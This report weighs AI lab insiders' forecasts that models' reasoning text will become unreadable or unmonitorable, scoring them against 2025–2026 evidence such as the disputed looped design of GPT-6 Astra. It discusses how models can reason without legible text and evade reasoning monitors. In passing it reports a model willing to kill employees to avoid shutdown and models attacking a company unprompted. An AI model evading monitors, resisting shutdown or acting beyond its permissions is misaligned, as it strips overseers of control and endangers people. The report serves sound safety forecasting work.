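# How Much Weight to Give AI Lab Insiders' Forecasts About Safety-Relevant Model Properties

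## What an insider forecast is and how forecasts are judged

People who work at AI companies often predict how their companies' models will change. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often plan around these predictions. Most are informal remarks in conversations, interviews or posts, with no probability, deadline or test of whether they came true. For example, the technology news outlet The Information reported a prediction about how long people will be able to read the text that leading AI models write while working through a problem: "One pessimistic OpenAI researcher said they give it about a year."

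Suppose an alignment researcher reads this halfway through building a program that scans such text for signs of misbehaviour. If the prediction is right, her program will be close to useless soon after it works, and she would do better to switch to methods that inspect a model's internal numbers directly. If it is wrong, switching would waste months of work on a safety method that could still have been useful. She doesn't know who the OpenAI researcher is or how sure they were. She may not even have the original wording, since Saleem retold the item in *In About A Year, We Might Lose The Ability To Detect* without the word "pessimistic" and wrote that the models' reasoning "will disintegrate". She has to decide whether to change her plan, and by how much.

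### Who counts as an insider

In this report, an insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of the models or plans of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models). This definition covers people in quite different positions.

Technical staff train and test the models. They see unreleased systems and failed experiments, though often only in their own part of the company. The OpenAI researcher in the news item is presumably one of them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was presumably also written mostly by technical staff. It examines how training and design choices affect the monitoring of models, and concludes that models "will become harder to monitor" as they get more intelligent.

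Executives see the work of many teams and know the company's plans. They also make those plans, so an executive's forecast of what the company's models will look like next year partly reflects what the executive has decided. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is an executive in this sense, but he also co-authored the technical study just mentioned, so the categories overlap.

Outside evaluators don't work for AI companies but get access to their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has rare permission to read models' raw reasoning because Apollo works with OpenAI and other companies, according to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026). Evaluators can sometimes compare companies, which company staff mostly cannot, but they see only what each company shows them.

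Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, so they may know little more about a new model than anyone else who reads the news. For example, when a press report claimed that OpenAI had changed the design of its GPT-6 Astra model, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, whose comment was conditional on the report being true.

### Forecasts, and statements that resemble them

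A forecast is a claim about the future that events can show to be wrong. Much of what insiders say about the future does not fit this definition, and they often mix forecasts with other kinds of statement, as Pachocki (2026) does in *An Alien Mind*. When he writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing", according to its evaluations, he is reporting on the present. His expectation that general AI progress will depend more and more on confidence in monitoring is a forecast, though a vague one. His concern that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence is a warning, and the "north stars" he lists, such as building an automated AI researcher, are goals. Near the end he writes that he "expect[s] and hope[s]" for voluntary slowdowns to become common, and a reader cannot tell how much of this is a forecast.

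Warnings are the easiest statements to mistake for forecasts. In July 2025, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that the chance to monitor models' reasoning "may be fragile". Six months later, the industry's own body made the same argument in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which describes a fragile window that technical and commercial pressures could close. Neither text gives a date or a probability, and both would be right whether or not the window closed. That is no fault in a warning meant to get developers to pay attention, but nobody can take a deadline from it. Pachocki went a little further, telling reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming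 unknowable* (2026). This forecast gives a direction but no size or date, so almost any decline in monitorability at any time would bear it out.

An insider's report on what a model is like now deserves more trust than the same person's forecast, because someone with access can check it today. But such a report goes out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI found that reasoning models "struggle to control" what they write in their reasoning, even when told that a monitor is watching. By September its document on Astra recorded a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added that models of the Astra class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant tests in which researchers told the model to try.

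### What the predictions are about

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, uses it as input, and continues from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out your working for a hard maths problem. Researchers call these notes the model's chain of thought, and call models trained to work this way reasoning models.

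Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the notes might reveal misbehaviour. First, a transformer, the standard design, has to pass any long enough sequence of dependent steps through the written text, because it has no other working memory for them. The model therefore needs to write on hard tasks. It also tends to write on easier tasks, which is useful but less dependable because it doesn't need to. Second, developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer rather than the notes, so the model has no direct incentive to make the notes look innocent. It also has no direct incentive to keep them in good English, which is why people fear they will turn into gibberish.

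Text is legible if a person or another model can read and understand it, and faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. A model could write a clear, sensible argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because that would require reading the model's internal computation as reasoning.

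Safety researchers mostly care about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats it as a property of both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it while the model stays the same. Uses of the term also differ in what evidence they cover. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions, outputs and any other available evidence, while many forecasts refer only to the chain of thought.

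These properties do not always occur together in practice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three AI models computer code, another model's reasoning about security flaws in it, that model's answer and the reference answer. For one of the models studied, the jury's verdicts fully matched the human ones 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a fluent explanation of a memory error that could not occur. In the team's other experiment, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Whether the written reasoning was faithful remained open.

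Latent reasoning, or neuralese, is extended reasoning in the model's internal numbers rather than in words people can read. Models already do some of their work this way, and AISI has tried to measure how much. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's estimate that Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model AISI tested.

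The researcher read a prediction about legibility, but her half-built program depends on monitorability. If the text stayed perfectly readable while the thinking that matters moved out of it, the OpenAI researcher's prediction would be wrong and the program would still be in trouble. AISI's testing suggests a broad decline in monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

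Companies' own plans also depend on being able to monitor models' chains of thought. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and the company treats monitorability as a central part of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI staff wrote in 2025 that understanding "how and when" monitorability might be lost was of the utmost importance. Insiders' views also already inform research planning. For a May 2026 report on how oversight could degrade, AISI drew on 25 expert interviews, some with people at frontier developers.

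### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, which is a written test for whether the event has happened. The word "illegible" doesn't provide one, but a grading scale from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind could. They have an AI model grade each chain of thought from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) through 2 (parts make sense and parts don't) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The unnamed researcher's remark could then be restated as a question that can be scored: on a fixed date, will the best reasoning models of at least two leading companies average below 2 on a fixed set of tasks?

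Even so, whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on the details of the test. Emmons and colleagues at DeepMind gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 99% of the maximum legibility score. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a comparison of 14 models, lists R1 among those that "often produce" illegible text. Part of the gap may arise because the DeepMind team graded only the reasoning behind correct answers. A forecast that R1 would be unreadable could be judged correct on the second test but would be badly wrong on the first.

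The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts that have a criterion and a probability. It is the average, over all the events, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of five events a 90% chance, another gives each 60%, and three of the five happen. The first forecaster's squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each event that happens and 0.9² = 0.81 for each that doesn't, so the average is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. The second forecaster's average is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the less confident forecaster did better. The more confident one did worse than someone who gave every event 50%, which would average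 0.25.

| Probability given to every event | Score if three of five happen | Score if four of five happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that the ranking would have reversed if one more event had happened. Five forecasts are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and most insiders have fewer on record.

The forecaster who said 60% was perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matched how often the events happened. But they showed no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A third forecaster who gave 80% to the three events that happened and 40% to the other two would score about 0.09. Discrimination is the valuable part for planning. If insiders have an advantage, it should be in knowing which changes are coming, and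 they can have that advantage while still being badly overconfident.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with questions mostly about world politics less than a year ahead. The paper's scores are halved here because they use an older version of the Brier score that comes out twice as large. In the second year, random guessing scored about 0.27 and the best individual scored 0.07. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.16.

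The tournament also produced evidence for starting from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. When trained forecasters tagged the principles behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo passes on the advice to start from the base rate and then adjust for the details of the case. For reasoning text, a crude starting point is that all five models Emmons and colleagues graded in 2025 scored above 97% on legibility. That suggests readable text was normal, though a snapshot of five models doesn't show how fast that can change.

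The OpenAI researcher's forecast of "about a year" can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't state a probability. If the researcher was 90% sure the change would happen by then, a miss would score 0.81. If they meant that it was as likely as not, a miss would score 0.25, and it would be unfair to call them a bad forecaster because of it.

### What to find out about the forecaster

When a forecast contains this little information, a reader has to judge it more by who made it. The reader needs to know what information the forecaster has access to, what they gain by making the forecast, and how well their past forecasts scored.

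Li and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might observe a model's reasoning: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a summary that the company has processed, and the explanation that users get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the raw text from users and show summaries instead, according to The Information, so most outsiders see only the summary and the explanation. An OpenAI researcher may well see the computation and the raw text, but only for OpenAI's models. Their prediction was about "the leading models", which includes models from companies whose raw text they probably couldn't read. What they saw at OpenAI may not hold for those models, since the comparison of 14 models found Anthropic's Claude models notably more legible than R1 and some others. Even people who can read the raw text may not understand it. Schoen, who has read a great deal of it,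 estimates that certain odd words that recur in it are too vague to interpret about two-thirds of the time.

What a forecaster gains from a forecast is harder to observe. In Fortune's account, Pachocki was answering criticism of his own company's model when he said that monitoring could grow more challenging, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". He may well be right. But he had an interest in denying that the difficulty depended on architecture changes and none in admitting that monitoring could get harder, so a reader can reasonably give the admission more weight.

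Past scores, where they exist, are very useful for judging a forecaster. Across the tournament's forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and about 70% of the top 2% stayed in the top 2% the following year. Those forecasters answered many questions with clear tests. Nobody can look up an anonymous source's record, and the researcher with the half-built program can't even find out whether this source has made such predictions before.

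## Predictions that AI reasoning would become unreadable, and what happened

Nobody can check how the OpenAI researcher's earlier predictions turned out, but the deadline for this one has passed. Several groups have measured models' reasoning since then, so we can compare their results with the prediction and with other people's forecasts from the same period.

### The predictions in date order

The earliest prediction with a date came from outside the companies. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In it, latent reasoning arrives in March 2027. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote the 2019 tournament review and had previously worked on governance at OpenAI. The date is a weaker commitment than one in a forecast, because the writers had to put every event in the story in some month. March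 2027 hasn't arrived, so the prediction is still open.

The Information's item about the pessimistic researcher seems to date from June 2025. Saleem's retelling is undated, but it describes an Anthropic study as recent. In that study, published in June 2025, a model was willing to cut off a server room's oxygen, killing employees, to avoid shutdown. The predicted "about a year" would then have ended around June 2026. As an example of unreadable reasoning, Saleem cites DeepSeek's R1, which solved a chemistry question correctly with reasoning that mixed real chemical terms with broken words and stray East Asian characters. Saleem adds that companies might deliberately give up legibility to improve performance.

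A month later, a position paper by Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability "may be fragile". Its roughly 40 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so few groups could have had more combined access, yet the paper gave no date for when monitorability might be lost. Tomek Korbak, one of the two lead authors, said more about possible causes in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, while working at OpenAI. Heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, might let the text drift away from readable English. Developers might also train the text to look nice, either directly or indirectly without meaning to. Korbak said that models were already using some words oddly, but it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

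A forum poster on the other side of the debate predicted that older models would still be able to follow 99% of new models' reasoning texts. This prediction is more precise than the researcher's because it specifies a reader and a threshold, though for many leading models only people with access to the raw texts can test it.

In December 2025 OpenAI published a conditional forecast alongside a large set of monitorability tests. Its staff found no material decline in monitorability during two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, but they warned that much larger runs might still reduce it. They also thought bigger models might be harder to monitor at a given level of ability. A bigger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

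As of May 2026, the experts AISI interviewed for the report *Loss of Oversight* still disagreed about whether latent reasoning designs would become dominant.

Pachocki's statements in September 2026 are the clearest from an executive. Axios reported that he told reporters monitoring models' thoughts would continue to get harder. Days later, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was already shrinking. In November, he and 14 co-authors at OpenAI repeated the forecast, this time with supporting experiments.

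| Date | Forecaster | Access | Wording or content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | First author had left OpenAI | Latent reasoning arrives | March 2027 |
| June 2025, apparently | OpenAI researcher in The Information | Presumably the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models | "they give it about a year" | About June 2026 |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | Staff of several companies, evaluators and academics | Monitorability "may be fragile" | None |
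| December 2025 | OpenAI | Staff | Much larger training runs could harm monitorability | None |
| September 2026 | Pachocki, in Axios | Executive | Monitoring will continue to get harder | None |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Staff and an executive | Models "will become harder to monitor" | None |

Only two of the six predictions have deadlines, and only one deadline has passed. The anonymous researcher risked being proved wrong in a way that the named insiders avoided.

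A retelling can change a prediction far more than Saleem's did. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, so he counts as an outside evaluator. Asked about timing in the US Senate, he answered "Minus 12 months", which, taken literally, puts the event a year in the past. It reached readers as "less than a year away". Anyone who planned around that version would be preparing for something that, on Hobbhahn's account, had already happened.

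### Reasoning text up to the summer of 2026

Later in 2025, the comparison of 14 reasoning models found illegible text in most of them. This does not confirm the researcher's prediction that people would lose the ability to read the text at all. A model can be counted for having some unreadable reasoning even if a person could follow most of what it writes.

OpenAI's models in particular showed signs of drift. Its o3 model, released in 2025, used certain words in ways that made little sense to a reader. In its reasoning on a set of hard science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. A later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, mixed languages more than its predecessors did. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The share was still small, and the foreign words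 often made sense in context.

People used the reasoning text anyway. OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable". In some of the tests behind this conclusion, researchers changed something in a model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and answers. Monitoring was weaker in some tests, and monitorability was very low in one that checked whether monitors could spot models telling users what they wanted to hear.

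In March 2026, about nine months into the researcher's year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI has an interest in saying this about its own models, but events that summer support it. In July, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. So around the time the researcher's year ended, the models' reasoning was still readable enough for investigators to depend on it.

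### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. The report cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI released the model two days later.

A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once and then produces the next token. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes anything. These extra steps of computation produce no text for a monitor to read. They also don't require more layers, so a company can get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

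According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further with such designs even if OpenAI did not.

Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means how many steps in a row a model can do before it has to write something. If GPT-4 could do 100 steps in a row per token, for example, Astra could do at most 200. A problem that needs 10,000 steps in a row would then require GPT-4 to write at least 100 tokens and Astra at least 50. On this argument, Astra still has to put much of its longer reasoning into text, and it would be wrong to call it a neuralese model.

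The argument's weakness is that a smarter model can do more with the same number of steps. With Astra, AISI's estimate of what models can do in maths without written working rose from about 6 minutes to about 40. Keeping depth within twice that of a 2023 model evidently still allowed a more than sixfold improvement over a much more recent one. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

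OpenAI's account of the design was unclear. Axios reported that the company disputed The Information's story and said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not intentionally. Hashim noted that Pachocki had not denied using recurrence. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra used some looping. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged that some people had read too much into the news.

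The measurements were less ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability fell from the level of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cause of the fall is still partly unknown. Pachocki had pointed to reasons unrelated to architecture (a model's basic design), and his September essay named three. First, models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at steering their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write nothing down.

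Pachocki did not include model design among his three causes. In November, the study he co-authored found that "some architectural changes" also improve what models can do without written reasoning. He may well have been right about the three causes he listed, but design was the one OpenAI had an interest in leaving out.

The forum author draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, looked at pretraining and design together. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. As companies lower it, their models reliably get better at working without written reasoning. If lower perplexity alone explained Astra's ability to do this, Astra should sit close to the line that earlier models form. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Astra was about 6.6 standard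 deviations above that line on one benchmark. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own line, which makes Astra look normal. The exact figure deserves little trust because it comes second-hand from an AI and the scatter around such a line is hard to estimate. But a gap anywhere near that size would be hard to explain by better pretraining alone.

### Scoring the June 2025 prediction

The researcher's remark has no resolution criterion, so any verdict depends on choosing one afterwards. Four seem reasonable.

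On the most generous reading, the prediction was only that some leading model would sometimes write unreadable reasoning. This was true, but R1's chemistry answer had already shown it when Saleem retold the prediction, so on this reading it deserves no credit as a forecast.

A criterion closer to the wording is whether most leading models' reasoning had become mostly unreadable. It hadn't by June 2026 or by December. OpenAI could still read its models' reasoning in March, investigators relied on that reasoning in July, and Pachocki wrote in September that chain-of-thought monitoring "continues to be critical" for studying Astra and similar models.

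Someone who builds monitors would care more about whether measured monitorability had fallen materially. OpenAI's results in December 2025 and March 2026 showed no sign of a serious fall, but Astra's results did, some 14 months after the prediction. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported a broad weakening, which makes it less likely that Astra was a one-off. So the prediction was probably wrong if "about a year" is a strict deadline, and roughly right if it allows some slack. How much slack to allow depends on how one turns such phrases into probabilities.

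The strictest criterion is that latent reasoning has replaced text, and there is no public evidence that this has happened in any leading model. Astra may be a step in that direction. Anyone settling a bet on latent reasoning, such as the market on the prediction site Manifold, has to decide whether a partly looped model counts.

| Criterion | By June 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
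| Some unreadable text in some leading model | Met, but already met when the prediction came out | Met |
| Most leading models' reasoning mostly unreadable | Not met | Not met |
| Material fall in measured monitorability | Probably not met | Met for OpenAI's leading model, with signs of a wider decline |
| Latent reasoning has replaced text | Not met | Not met |

If the researcher had put the chance at 70%, the Brier score would be 0.09 under any criterion that was met and 0.49 under any that was not, so the researcher could look like a good or bad forecaster depending on the criterion used.

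The fairest reading of "give it about a year" is that people would no longer be able to read most of the text, and on that reading the prediction failed. Still, an alignment researcher who responded by starting some work on other methods would have been better prepared for September 2026 than one who ignored the prediction, though partly by luck. The prediction was that the text would turn into gibberish, but Pachocki lists causes that have little to do with gibberish, namely that models could do more without writing and had more control over what they did write.

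### The trend in tasks done without written reasoning

A forecaster with no inside knowledge could have extrapolated a trend instead. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* examines how much models can do without writing out any reasoning. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that include maths, coding and general knowledge. For each model, it estimates a 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's was roughly three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every year since 2019.

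If the doubling continued, the horizon *t* years after GPT-5.5 would be 3 × 2^*t* minutes, or 6 minutes after one year and 12 after two. Running the formula back seven years gives about 1.5 seconds for GPT-2, which is consistent with a model that could do little more than continue a sentence.

Astra came out in the same year as GPT-5.5, so the trend would have put it below 6 minutes. AISI's 40 minutes came from a different test, with strong maths students as the comparison, so the two levels are not comparable. The jump on AISI's own test is more informative. From one model to the next, the time rose from 6 minutes to 40, which is about 2.7 doublings, or nearly three years of progress at the old pace. According to Barlark's summary, draganover estimated 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range from 15 to 50. Even 15 minutes would be more than two doublings above GPT-5.5.

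The trend was right about the direction of change but far off on its size. It was still more useful than the researcher's remark, because it measured something that turned out to matter and gave a number, so anyone could see how far off it was and adjust. But it did not show whether the text itself would stay readable, and like any extrapolation, it could not account for a new design.

The people who could have anticipated a break in the trend worked at OpenAI. Any employee who knew in early 2026 that the next model might use recurrent depth had good reason to expect one. But OpenAI's public message in March was reassuring, and the design became public only through an anonymous source. Insiders' most valuable knowledge is probably of unannounced plans, which companies are least likely to let them discuss.

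### Whether anyone foresaw the size of the decline

None of the insiders who predicted a decline in monitorability put a number on it. AISI is the clearest case of a group that expected the decline and was still surprised by its speed. In May 2026 it described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention, but some of the weakening it reported in December was faster than it had expected.

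Insiders were better at identifying causes. In December 2025, OpenAI suggested that bigger models would do more thinking without writing it out, which is close to one of the causes that Pachocki gave nine months later. OpenAI had tested this by training a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and comparing them at equal ability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly, though slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model only once, and at least one was out of line with the rest, so the evidence was only suggestive, but it pointed in the right direction.

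The March 2026 study is a weaker example. OpenAI wanted to know whether models could shape their own reasoning text, since a model that can might be able to hide things, but its researchers tested something simpler. They gave 13 models ordinary problems with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Across more than 13,000 such tasks, no leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

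Reinforcement learning seemed to weaken this control further. In one small open model trained on maths, the compliance rate fell more than tenfold during training. Since companies were increasingly using reinforcement learning, a reader could easily have concluded that models would stay bad at controlling their reasoning.

That did not hold for the next generation. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. Korbak and his colleague Micah Carroll worked on both studies, so some of the people best placed to know reported a different effect within eight months.

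In March they had been careful to say that they did not know why control was low or whether it would last, and they recommended the test as an early warning. A reader would have been wrong to treat their measurement as a forecast. The tenfold fall came from a single small model trained only on maths problems, which was a weak basis for predicting the effect of a frontier company's training.

### What reading the raw text added

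Whether text stays legible is a separate question, which an evaluator and an outside analyst argued about at length on a public forum in 2026. The evaluator had read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. The analyst had seen only published examples of it, but had read a great deal of reasoning from models whose reasoning is publicly visible, such as DeepSeek's.

The evaluator thought that if developers reward only the final answer, words in the reasoning gradually change meaning, and the text gets harder to monitor unless someone works to prevent it. One piece of evidence was R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek model whose reasoning mixed languages and repeated itself so much that DeepSeek added training on readable examples to produce R1. The other was o3, whose reasoning used peculiar vocabulary.

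The analyst saw o3 as the exception. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and several other companies wrote in much more ordinary English, though some were more capable than o3 or had probably had more reinforcement learning. If that training reliably made text unreadable, at least one of them should have written like o3. The analyst thought legibility depends on messy details, such as the kind of reasoning a model starts from, and could improve or worsen. R1-Zero was also weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable. In the 14-model comparison it scored 4.59 for illegibility, barely worse than R1's 4.30, so either DeepSeek's repair had done little or the scores were unreliable.

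The evaluator replied that readable text from other companies proves very little, because outsiders don't know whether those companies trained the text to be readable. This was a fair point, since even OpenAI, whose policy is not to grade models' reasoning during training, has disclosed doing so by accident for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it found no clear loss of monitorability. But the analyst persuasively answered that if unreadable text supports the theory, and readable text only means that somebody must have intervened, it is hard to see what a model could write that would count against the theory.

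The analyst's argument was more useful for forecasting because developers intervene in training, and a forecast of what their models will write has to account for that. The evaluator may still be right about what training does when nobody intervenes. The OpenAI researcher may have made a similar mistake. In mid-2025, someone reading raw reasoning at OpenAI would probably have been reading o3's, which by the analyst's account was the strangest of any leading model's, and could naturally have expected other models' reasoning to become similar. A researcher at another company with just as much access, but to more readable reasoning, might have made a less alarming forecast.

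Access did settle one factual question. Some of o3's oddest passages repeat the same few words over and over, and the two sides had been arguing about what these loops meant. Reasoning from before the model's safety training contained far fewer of them, although it still had new terms whose meanings shifted. The safety training had apparently made the text worse, which surprised both sides. An outsider could not have discovered this without the company's help.

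The evaluator also has reason to worry even though most text is still readable. If companies keep reasoning legible by training it to look right, the text may reveal less about what the model is doing, and a monitor that depends on it could fail even when every sentence makes sense.

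## How experts' forecasts of AI progress have scored

Tournaments and panels are better evidence of how well knowledgeable people forecast AI than a few remarks about unreadable reasoning, because their organisers put the same questions to many people, set deadlines and written criteria for judging the answers, and score them afterwards. But most of the experts who take part don't work at AI companies, and most of the questions are about what AI will be able to do rather than whether anyone will be able to oversee it.

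Forecasts can also take years to score. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts. Some of the deadlines were more than six years away. By June 2023, only 69 of the questions had a clear answer (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

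From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their unusually accurate records on scored questions. Many superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of the US intelligence tournament that Kokotajlo reviewed.

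By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four concerned tests of AI: MATH (competition maths), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
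|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Neither group thought any of the four was more likely than not, but the experts were much less wrong. If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

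The experts' success on these four questions is closer to passing one test than four. All four outcomes happened largely because language models got better at reasoning faster than people expected, so anyone who predicted that would have done well on every question.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared, partly because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was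 0.01 million.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Some of their accuracy about AI may therefore reflect ordinary optimism about new technology rather than knowledge of the field.

FRI also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and one continuing the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining several people's forecasts therefore mattered far more than choosing the right kind of person.

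The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and views on each risk were close to zero.

### Smaller studies

In a 2025 FRI study of AI and biological risk, biosecurity experts and superforecasters predicted when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the study came out. Anyone who had run the test on the newest model would have made a better forecast, so for questions like this, access to current models helps more than forecasting skill.

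Forecasts seem to be more accurate when the deadline is closer. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked several hundred people to forecast AI's progress during the year. They came fairly close on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

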